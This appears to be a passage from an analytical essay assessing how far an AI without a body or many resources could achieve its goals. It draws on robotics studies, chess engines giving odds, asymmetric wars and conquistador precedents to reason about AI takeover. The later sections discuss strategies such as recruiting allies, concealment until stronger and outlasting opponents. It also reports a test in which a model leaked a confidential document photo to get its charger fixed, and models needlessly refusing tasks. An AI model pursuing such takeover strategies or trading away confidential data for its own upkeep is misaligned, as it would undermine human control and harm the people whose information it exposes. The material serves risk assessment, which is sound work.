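At any moment the walker has one foot on the ground and is tipping forward over it, like a pole beginning to fall. The other leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum. Its foot lands ahead of the body and catches the fall, and the legs then swap roles. Each landing costs the walker some energy, which the slope replaces. For a walker of mass m that takes steps of length L down a slope of angle γ, gravity supplies

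energy per step = m g L sin γ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 5 kg walker taking 30 cm steps down a slope that drops 1 m in every 40 gains about 0.37 joules per step, roughly what it takes to lift an apple 40 cm.

The walker even regulates its own speed. For a given step length, each landing removes a roughly fixed share of its kinetic energy. A walker going too fast therefore loses more energy than the slope supplies and slows down, and one going too slowly speeds up. McGeer had to choose the leg lengths, weights and foot shapes so that the swinging leg would arrive in time, but the walker then needed no computation to walk.

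Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014) note in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* that human walking needs active control only while the foot is on the ground, because gravity and the leg's build produce most of the swing.

McGeer's passive walker works without a controller, but it can only walk downhill. It stops on level ground, and it can't turn or climb. Most tasks need more than one behaviour.

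### How a body's limits shrink the controller

Montúfar and colleagues asked how small a controller can be and still produce everything a given body can do. They describe an agent as a loop. The world is in some state w, which includes the position of the agent's body. The sensors give a reading s, the controller picks a command a, and the world moves to a new state w′.

Three sets of probabilities link these parts. The sensor channel β gives the chance of each reading in each state of the world. The policy π gives the chance that the controller picks each command after each reading. The world channel α gives the chance of each new state after each command. The theory holds β and α fixed because together they describe the agent's body and surroundings, so learning can change only π.

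The agent's behaviour is what happens in the world, whatever commands produced it:

P(w → w′) = Σₛ Σₐ β(w; s) π(s; a) α(w, a; w′)

Two policies are equivalent if they produce the same observable behaviour, P. A robot's body makes many policies equivalent because it limits how the robot can move. For example, a knee can move only to a neighbouring position in one time step, whatever command the controller sends, so different commands can produce the same movement.

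One can count how many of the numbers in a policy matter. A policy gives the probability of each command after each reading. With |S| possible readings and |A| possible commands, it has |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities after each reading must add up to 1. Suppose a robot leg has four readings and three commands (bend, straighten and straighten hard). Its policy has 4 × 2 = 8 independent numbers. If the leg straightens by one notch per step however hard the motor pushes, the two straightening commands do the same thing and only four numbers matter. If noise alone also decides which of two readings appears, those two readings are interchangeable and only three numbers matter.

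Montúfar and colleagues call what is left the embodied behaviour dimension, d. They prove that, for any behaviour the body can produce, some policy produces it using at most |S| + d combinations of reading and command. The controller needs at least |S| combinations because it must do something after each reading, and at most d more to mix commands at random. In the example, seven of the 12 possible combinations are enough.

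The saving grows if only some behaviours matter. A robot that only walks forward will never get the sensor readings it would get upside down, so its controller doesn't need a response to them. One can then work out d for only the readings that occur in the behaviours that matter.

The paper applies this to a controller called a conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network in which hidden units connect binary inputs to binary outputs. With k inputs and n outputs, ½ · 2ᵏ(2ⁿ − 1) hidden units are enough to represent every possible policy. If the network only has to produce what the body can do within the chosen readings, |S| + d − 1 are enough.

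The study tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with 12 joints. Each joint's sensor and motor had 16 possible values, or four bits each, so the robot's controller had 48 binary inputs and 48 binary outputs. The study's lower bound shows that a network able to represent every conceivable policy would need at least about 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units, which is more than any computer could hold. By the general formula, about 4 × 10²⁸ would be enough.

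The researchers then required only a single walking gait. They recorded 100,000 sensor readings from a robot walking in that gait and kept the 63 most common distinct readings, which covered 80% of the data. They estimated d at 3, so the formula gave 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units. To check this figure, they trained 100 networks at each size from 1 to 100 hidden units, ran each network on the robot ten times for 30 seconds, and took the best distance for each size. The best distance approached the original gait's 20.6 metres at close to 65 hidden units.

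The fall from 10²⁸ to 65 is impressive but needs careful interpretation. Nearly all of the 65 comes from the 63 readings, which were so few because the robot had to perform only one gait. A controller that also had to turn, climb and get up after a fall would encounter more readings and need more units. The researchers chose the 80% cut-off by judgement, although they did so before seeing the results. The theory covers only controllers that respond to the current reading alone, so it doesn't apply directly to a planner with a memory.

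The proof shows how a body can make control simpler by removing options that the controller would otherwise have to handle. Some of those options might have been useful for another task. An AI would gain most from a body suited to its goal and might gain very little from one built for something else.

### Bodies that learn faster

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) tested in simulation whether some bodies make learning easier. Each body had a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, joined by motorised hinges. About 10¹⁸ designs were possible.

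Every run began with 576 different bodies. Each body's neural network learned to control it by trial and error over 5 million interactions with the environment, and the network's performance at the end of training was the body's fitness. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies and copied the fittest with a small change, such as an extra pair of limbs, a longer limb or a joint that could turn further. The copy's network started learning again from random settings. A typical run covered about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

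The bodies evolved in three environments. In the first they had to cross flat ground, and in the second they had to cross hills, steps and rubble that changed every time. In the third and hardest, they also had to push a box to a target across similar terrain. The researchers took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained each from scratch on eight new tasks, including patrolling, getting past obstacles, escaping from a hollow, climbing a slope, pushing a box uphill and moving a ball.

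The bodies from the hardest environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The gap was wider with only a fifth of the training. Every network started from random settings, so the differences came from the bodies.

Gupta and colleagues' preprint also measures how fast the bodies learned. Within ten generations, the average time the best bodies needed to reach a set standard had halved. In one family line that evolved on flat ground, the eighth-generation body's final performance was twice that of its first-generation ancestor, and it matched the ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time. The program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training, but later generations also learned faster.

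A likely reason is that the later bodies were steadier and wasted less energy. Within the same generation, bodies that used less energy also learned faster and performed better. This fits the passive walker, since a body that tends to stay upright leaves less for the controller to learn. But the evidence is a correlation, and the researchers describe the explanation as partial.

*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* measured how much robots improved through learning when their bodies evolved, and compared this with a control group whose bodies were replaced at random in each generation. Controllers evolved in both groups, so the benefit from learning grew over the generations in both, but it grew faster when the bodies also evolved.

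These experiments all compare one body with another on physical tasks. They support the claim that a good body helps an agent learn to move and push objects, but they provide no evidence that a body would help an AI learn law or programming, or that an AI without one learns those subjects slowly.

### Language models in charge of a robot

Companies that put language models into robots usually divide the work between two models. An orchestrator decides what to do next, and an executor turns each decision into joint angles and gripper positions. The executor is usually a vision-language-action model, which generates movements from camera images and an instruction.

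Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI models in real settings, tested the orchestrator alone in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a small wheeled robot simple enough to need no executor. The language model could drive a given distance, turn, take photographs, look at a map, go to a point on it and exchange messages with people. The overall job was to bring someone butter, which the researchers divided into five parts that they also tested separately. Six models tried each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

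| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
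| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average over all the tasks, at 40%. People averaged 95%.

Some of the failures were spatial. Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while trying to get a better look at a bag, turned back too far, and gave up, saying "I'm lost!" Its 60% score on the route-planning task was probably luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, through walls, and repeated failures sometimes let the robot drift around the corner. Andon Labs' post *LLM robots can't pass butter* adds that the models often made much too large movements.

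The two tasks with the worst results had little to do with movement. Waiting for a reply needs no motor skill, yet Grok 4 went back to its charging dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. A body gave these models more actions, but they lacked some of the judgement needed to use them. They also misjudged the body itself. Llama 4 Maverick turned tasks down because it had no arms, although its instructions explained what the robot was. Another run ended when the robot drove off the edge of a staircase while trying to photograph the stairs as a warning.

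Extra training on robot data didn't obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned to reason about physical settings, averaged 27%. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such tuning doesn't seem to improve this kind of practical intelligence much. The comparison is weak, though, because Google doesn't disclose which model it tuned, and the speed of Gemini ER 1.5 suggests it may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

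A body also adds needs, such as recharging. In a separate test, the researchers let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model sent a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without understanding what it showed. The guarantee that an extra asset can't hurt holds only for assets that need no upkeep, so it doesn't cover a robot that has to recharge.

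All six models date from 2025, and later results with a different robot suggest that such scores go out of date quickly.

### A robot dog, ten months apart

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a robot dog to each of two teams of four employees and asked them to make it fetch a beach ball. None of the employees were robotics experts, and only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team had not managed this by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

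The test was small, with one team on each side and a single day of work, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But when Anthropic's researchers had tried Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, without human help, it couldn't even connect to the robot.

Ilie and colleagues repeated the tasks in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but otherwise didn't help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, averaged over three trials. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that had used Claude.

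Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but didn't have enough control to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting each push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that did it. In the terms of the pump example, the job was feasible with this body, but the model lacked the skill.

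The 38-fold gain in speed is therefore mostly a gain in programming. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer had already solved walking and balance, and that no task required the model to control individual joints. The result still matters when judging an AI's assets, because an AI has to connect to unfamiliar hardware before it can use it as a body. Anthropic hadn't set out to improve its models at robotics, and the gain came from general progress.

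Executor models control the robot's joints. According to Sharrock and colleagues, these models were the limiting factor in 2025 demonstrations such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers, so a more capable orchestrator would not have helped much. Robots also need to respond quickly, which is one reason companies use small orchestrators. The robot company Figure used one with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have.

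Progress in executors is hard to measure with a single score. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboLab-120, in which staff at the chip company NVIDIA test models in simulation, and RoboArena, which runs experiments in the real world. It also notes that tests of mobile robots take so long to build and run that most of the excitement is about handling objects. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that the field has yet to agree on its definition or core challenges. A high score in simulation is thus poor evidence that a robot could change a pump in a room it has never seen. Trials with a real robot in an unfamiliar building would be much better.

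### Is movement really harder than reasoning?

Opus 4.7 wrote robot software in minutes but couldn't nudge a ball to its target. This looks like a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines easily do much that people find hard but struggle with perception and movement that people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

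Moravec's explanation resembles Brooks's. The parts of the brain that control sensing and movement evolved over a billion years, so people sense and move without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thinks it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. For example, people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

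Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested it, and thinks the pattern comes from the choice of examples. Suppose 100 tasks fall evenly into four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. You then can't predict how hard a task is for AI from how hard it is for people. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If we leave those out, all the tasks that are easy for people among the remaining 50 are hard for AI, and the paradox seems to hold perfectly.

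Narayanan also gives computer vision as a counterexample. People cited it as a hard problem that illustrated the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind the breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. Narayanan therefore calls it false comfort to assume that robotics will improve only slowly. As for reasoning, he argues that machines do it well only in closed domains such as chess, and that a system may not be able to learn abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without everything animal brains learned first. This is close to Brooks's view. The Fermat proof doesn't settle whether he is right, because formal mathematics also has fixed rules, though it is a far larger domain than chess.

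Readers of AI as Normal Technology defended the paradox on other grounds. One noted that 32 bytes are enough to record the position of the pieces on a chessboard (64 squares at four bits each), while exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, would not be enough to fully describe the physical state of a flower. Physical tasks can be expected to be difficult because a robot has to act on a world with far more detail than any game, although it doesn't need a full description of a flower to pick it.

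*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* suggests that the paradox was originally a claim that reasoning needs little computation, while perception and movement need a lot. Whether that claim holds depends on the body. The passive walker needs no computation to walk down its slope, and the six-legged robot needed only a small network for its gait. If a movement takes enormous computing power, the body may be badly suited to it.

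Narayanan's objection seems right if the paradox is meant as a law covering all tasks. It is weaker against the narrower observation that robots in 2026 are much worse at delicate physical work than language models are at programming, because that compares only two groups of tasks. But the observation describes one moment and gives no reason to think the gap will last, and a similar gap in vision closed quickly.

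### What a missing body rules out

One can judge how much the lack of a body limits an AI's pursuit of a particular goal by checking the plan for steps that change or measure something physical. Many plans have no such steps, including those for proving a theorem, writing software, moving money between accounts, breaking into a computer or deceiving someone in writing. These tasks need computers that somebody keeps running, but a robot would add nothing, since systems without bodies have shown they can reason.

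If a plan does have a physical step, it matters whether the AI can direct something that can carry it out. A robot dog that belongs to someone else serves as the AI's body while the AI has effective control of it. People can also carry out physical steps for it. In those cases, lacking its own body only makes the AI's goal harder, as it did for the AI that had to hire a plumber.

An AI can't achieve a goal if a necessary physical step has to happen somewhere with no machine it can direct and nobody who will act for it, or if the step needs a measurement that nobody has taken and no sensor can supply. Slow control can also make a goal infeasible. If a bolt shears and a pump starts to fall, an AI that sends its robot one command every few seconds can't catch the pump, although a small controller inside the robot might.

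Some tasks fall between these cases because a robot is available but the AI handles it badly, as with fetching the ball. The AI's skill can improve without any new asset. Anthropic's models went from failing to connect to a robot dog to programming most of its job alone in about ten months. Assessors who rely on an AI's lack of skill to limit what it can do should therefore name the model and the date of the test, and repeat the test with every new model.

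## How far skill makes up for missing resources

A skilful side can beat a better-supplied one if the gap in resources is not too large. To judge what an AI with few assets could achieve, it would help to know how much extra skill makes up for a given shortage. We can estimate this from contests in which people have measured both skill and resources. Chess gives the most precise figures. Wars and conquests are closer to what people fear from AI, but their outcomes are much harder to attribute to skill or resources separately.

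### An amateur against a chess engine

When a strong chess player meets a weak one, they can even out the game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which players call giving odds. Chess also puts a number on skill, the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference D between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A master is rated about 2200 and an ordinary grandmaster about 2500.

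In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal puts his own chess rating at about 1100. Stockfish 14, a leading chess engine, is rated about 3549, so he should win about one game in 1.3 million against it. He then played Stockfish with some of its pieces missing.

| Stockfish lacked | Games played | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a rook | about 50 | about 2% |
| two bishops | 4 | about 50% |
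| its queen | 10 | about 90% |

Four games are very few, so the result without the bishops is only a rough guide.

Against the chess engine Stockfish, titotal did far worse when the engine lacked a rook than when it lacked two bishops, though the usual count values a rook at five points and two bishops at six. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game. Until then he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time he could use his extra rook, the engine had won back most of the difference.

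With an extra queen, he could follow a simple plan of avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. He began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a proportionally larger advantage, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. A player would need a rating of about 3900 to win 90% of games against Stockfish with all its pieces, so the queen was worth about 2800 Elo points to him.

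*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly concludes, from a calculation, that even an intelligence beyond all human ability can't overcome a disadvantage such as a missing queen. It assumes that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. Losing the queen would then lower AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, from about 3500 to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should "reliably crush" it. Under the Elo formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead has an expected score of 99.7%.

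### Engines trained to give odds

Nobody had trained Stockfish or AlphaZero to start a game with pieces missing. An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply. If it starts without its queen, every move loses against the strongest reply, so this method hardly helps it choose.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, and its developers have adapted it to giving odds. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) describes their early attempts. They first used ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Its play quickly got worse as they removed more pieces. When bishops were missing, the network seemed to play as if they were still on the board, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses that their absence created.

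The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games on the chess site Lichess, the training used a model of how people play, and Leela works by exploiting human weaknesses. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a way for engines to look ahead that favours more challenging positions, and reports that it gives them a big boost in odds games.

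LeelaKnightOdds, a chess bot that starts without a knight, has done far better than titotal's experiment would suggest. The Spectator reported that it beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2. He had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela bots, thought this was a good result for a human. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, he notes that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier games and won none.

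Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela played without a rook. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match of bullet chess, an even faster format, when Leela played without its queen.

Humans do much better against a handicapped chess engine when they have more time. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela for prize money, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five of its 31 games without a rook. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321. In blitz, also without a rook, it had performed at 2909 against players from the world's top 50, so having hours instead of minutes was worth about 600 Elo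 points to the humans.

In a 2026 blitz challenge, Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14. The runner-up lost 32–25, and nobody else came close. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, because it tended to close the position and make its opponents find a way to win.

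These estimates come mostly from the people who run the bots, and they give the rating at which a human should score 50%:

| Leela lacks | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | about 2600 | above the level of the world's top 50 |
| a rook | about 2400 | about 2900 |
| two knights | about 2000 | no estimate |
| its queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | no estimate | about 2600 |
| its queen | no estimate | close to 2400 |

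The figure for a knight in slow games is consistent with a January 2025 match between the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and the chess engine Leela, which played without one of its knights. Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message Blass quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

An international master, rated about 2400, now roughly breaks even against Leela when the engine plays blitz without its queen or slow chess without a rook. The forecast that a grandmaster would easily beat a superhuman engine without its queen is badly wrong for blitz, where a grandmaster rated 2500 would be only about 100 points above the break-even level and should score about 64%. The forecast may still be right for slow games. If the extra time is worth 600 points there too, the break-even level falls to about 1800 and the grandmaster should score about 98%.

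It may also have been right about AlphaZero itself, which never had this training. The mistake was to treat one program's result as a limit on intelligence in general. Someone could make a similar mistake with AI systems today by testing a model that has had no practice at working with few assets and assuming that a trained one would do no better.

### Why the exchange rate keeps changing

A 2024 estimate from Leela Chess Zero equated a point of material with roughly 70 Elo points, about a third of what the forecast assumed. The rate varies, though. The later estimates for slow games put the difference between playing without a knight and playing without a rook at 200 Elo points, or about 125 per point of material. Better software also changes the rate. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that a larger network made the queenless bot about 50 Elo points stronger in tests against other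 bots.

In chess, the value of a knight handicap also depends on the weaker player's skill. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks the knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is an international master, about 600 when Kaufman plays students rated near 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. The handicap matters less between weak players because they soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. Similarly, people with far more resources than an AI would benefit from them only as far as they could use them well.

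Some of the online results probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop playing or choose a harder game, while those who keep losing carry on. People may also play worse because they copy Leela's fast pace. A reader adds that people may give up early in games that don't affect their rating. Humans also learn with practice, and one reader with a blitz rating of around 2470 lost his first games against the queenless bot but had won more than half after about 70 games.

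In Jerusalem, nobody beat the rookless Leela with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The score compares a player's moves with an engine's. Against a perfect opponent, an engine without a rook or a queen has essentially no winning plan, just as the delivery van had no workable route with 19 units of fuel. Leela wins because people make mistakes, and it gives them many chances to do so. Whether an AI's goal is feasible may therefore depend on how many mistakes its opponents make, and a skilful AI can increase that number.

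Some handicaps would still be too large for any engine to overcome. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life beat the chess engine Leela on his ninth attempt when it played without its bishops and knights. He kept exchanging pieces until so few remained that he could examine every threat.

### Wars between unequal sides

The political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength as follows:

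ratio = ½ × (strong side's population × armed forces) ÷ (weak side's population × armed forces)

He halved the strong side's figure because strong states usually have other commitments. He counted a war as asymmetric if the ratio was at least 5. For example, in 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, which gives a ratio of about 50 after the halving.

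Multiplying population by number of troops makes the gaps look larger than they are. A state with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its troops scores about ten times as high, which already passes the threshold. Many of these wars were therefore far less uneven than a contest between one AI system and the world's governments would be.

Arreguín-Toft then classified each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct strategy uses armed forces to destroy or block the enemy's forces, while an indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will to fight. A strong side attacks indirectly through what he calls barbarism, mainly the systematic targeting of civilians, and a weak side defends indirectly through guerrilla warfare.

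The weak side won 23.2% of the 151 wars in which both sides used the same kind of approach, direct or indirect, and 63.6% of the 22 in which they used opposite kinds. He argues that this is because opposite approaches make wars last longer. Guerrillas avoid the battles that a stronger army would win, and the longer the war lasts, the more pressure the strong side's leaders face at home to end it. Wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 for the others.

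A weak side can learn a better approach, as North Vietnam did. After its regular units lost most of their large battles against American forces, the leadership studied these battles and shifted more of its resources to the guerrilla campaign in the South. But strong sides also learn. In the Caucasus, fighters kept ambushing Russian columns from the forests until the Russians cut the forests down and brought up heavy artillery.

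The 63.6% figure is shaky because it represents only 14 wars out of 22. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so if three of the 14 were stalemates, the weak side won only half. He also had to give each war a single code. If the strategies changed during a war, he used the last pair, and if several were in use at once, he judged which had mattered most. The American war in Vietnam involved four combinations of strategies, and he coded it as a war of opposite approaches. Knowing who won could easily influence such a judgement.

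Selection is a bigger problem. The dataset includes only wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out weak sides that gave in without fighting. It also lacks information on many civil and colonial wars. And it excludes wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal, where a weak side might have gained resources during the war.

Weak sides didn't choose their strategies at random. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who will feed and inform them, so a side that can fight this way already has important assets. Arreguín-Toft checked one such asset, support from outside the country. Weak sides without it were still three times as likely to win when their approach was the opposite of the strong side's as when it was the same.

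The political scientist Andrew Mack argued earlier that weak sides win because they care more, since a weak side may be fighting for its survival while the strong side is not. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often become very determined once at war, and that Mack's theory can't explain why weak sides have won increasingly often. Neither theory is about intelligence. The data measure how well one side's strategy fits the other's, and we can only assume that a more intelligent side would tend to choose a better strategy.

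Most of these weak sides were also defending themselves, and won if the strong side withdrew. North Vietnam, for example, did not have to occupy Washington to win. The dataset is therefore better evidence that a weak AI could be hard to get rid of than that it could take control of anything.

### Conquest with a few hundred soldiers

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about cases in which a small force took control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, was responding to the argument that an AI can take over the world only if it becomes stronger than everyone else combined.

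| Commander | His own force | What he attacked | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 men at first | Aztec empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | some of the Inca generals, and puppet rulers |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 European soldiers | key ports around the Indian Ocean | local allies in many of his fights |

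Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Afonso had better technology than their enemies, but doesn't think it was good enough to explain their conquests. Their guns were slow and scarce, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and left. He gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, and suggests that the Europeans were better at these because they had more experience of such campaigns.

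Cortés is the clearest example of skill making up for missing resources. He attacked or befriended the peoples he met on his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and many of them resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When the governor of Cuba sent troops to arrest him, he defeated them and took the survivors into his army. A revolt later drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned with the Tlaxcalans and other allies. By the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, but his allies made the two armies roughly similar in size.

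Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a commander wins a small battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next battle. If each victory doubled his force, an army of 500 would grow to 128,000 after eight victories. If he lost more soldiers in each victory than he gained, he would soon have none left. A reader of the talk compared this to an epidemic. A slight advantage may be enough for continued growth, and the final size then depends more on how many people there are to win over than on how large the advantage was. Kokotajlo agreed. If this is right, the number of opponents that a given amount of skill can make up for is not fixed.

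### Disease, technology and the choice of cases

In a reply to the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that the Spanish conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Within years, it had killed 60% to 90% of the population, according to a source Barnett quotes. He also points out that Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

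Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He argued that even if disease had weakened the American empires by 90%, the conquistadors would still have beaten opponents about 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett objected that an empire that loses most of its people becomes disorganized as well as smaller. Its chain of command breaks down, many survivors are sick or disabled, and nobody knows what is happening or whom to blame, so small forces can do things they could never do against a functioning state.

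Kokotajlo thought the key question was whether people would have allied with the Spanish without the epidemic. He noted that Cortés had already allied with the Tlaxcalans when smallpox arrived. He still added a caveat to his essay limiting its conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three history books. His reading is relevant evidence, but he is not a historian. He also suggested checking whether small groups of outsiders seized large territories in Europe during the Black Death. He expected that they mostly hadn't, which would suggest that disease alone isn't enough.

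Another objection is that technology mattered much more than Kokotajlo allows. A reader quotes a military historian who considers Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. On this view, horses, steel, ships or disciplined formations could each have given the invaders an overwhelming advantage. The same historian describes Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo agreed that technology was the main factor but thought skill was also needed. We can't tell from his cases how much skill contributed, since each commander had both skill and better technology.

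Kokotajlo may have picked unusual successes. He answers that three such conquests by people from the same small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there were no comparable failures to leave out. This is a fair answer for the Americas but a weaker one for the rest of the world, because he found Afonso by looking for a third success. When asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said there had probably been failed attempts on India. The cases show that a small force with these advantages can sometimes succeed, but we can't say how often without a count of all the attempts.

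People also allied with the conquistadors for reasons besides their skill. The conquistadors claimed to represent a powerful kingdom that would send more troops, which probably helped them get an audience with rulers who could have killed them. Local peoples were also already looking for allies against the Aztecs.

### What carries over to AI

A chess player can't recruit allies, buy pieces or decline to play, and can improve the balance of pieces only by capturing some or promoting a pawn. In a real conflict, an AI might earn money, persuade people to help it or put off any confrontation until it is stronger. So although the handicap at the start of a chess game is a reasonable measure of what the engine has to overcome, an AI's current assets are a poor measure of what it would have during a conflict. For example, nearly all of the army that took Tenochtitlán joined Cortés after he landed.

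People can also do all of these things, and they start with far more resources. They can form alliances between governments, spend money on defence and use other AI systems they trust. titotal suggests that these resources might let a less intelligent AI under human control beat a much more intelligent rogue AI. Humans may also be able to avoid the conflict by switching the computers off, an option the Aztecs never had against the Spanish.

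titotal thinks that secrets, betrayal, new technology and the much larger number of possible strategies all make intelligence count for more in reality than in chess. On the other side he puts the size of the imbalance. An AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. A reader objects that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself at its weakest moment, and that noticing deception is itself a contest of intelligence. The reader also points out that people reliably beat computer opponents in strategy games even when the game gives the computer vast extra resources. Those opponents are usually poor players, though, so this mostly confirms that resources are worth little to someone who can't use them.

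Practice may be the most important difference. The Leela bots had played more than a million odds games on Lichess by December 2025, and their developers could adjust them after any defeat. The conquistadors had earlier campaigns to learn from. An AI trying to take control of something important might get one attempt, against people it had never faced in such a situation. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes an argument that AI systems under close supervision would have this disadvantage, because one that fails and gets caught may be much worse off. An AI could make up for some of its lack of practice by using simulations or learning from other systems' failures, but it couldn't be sure that real people would react the same way.

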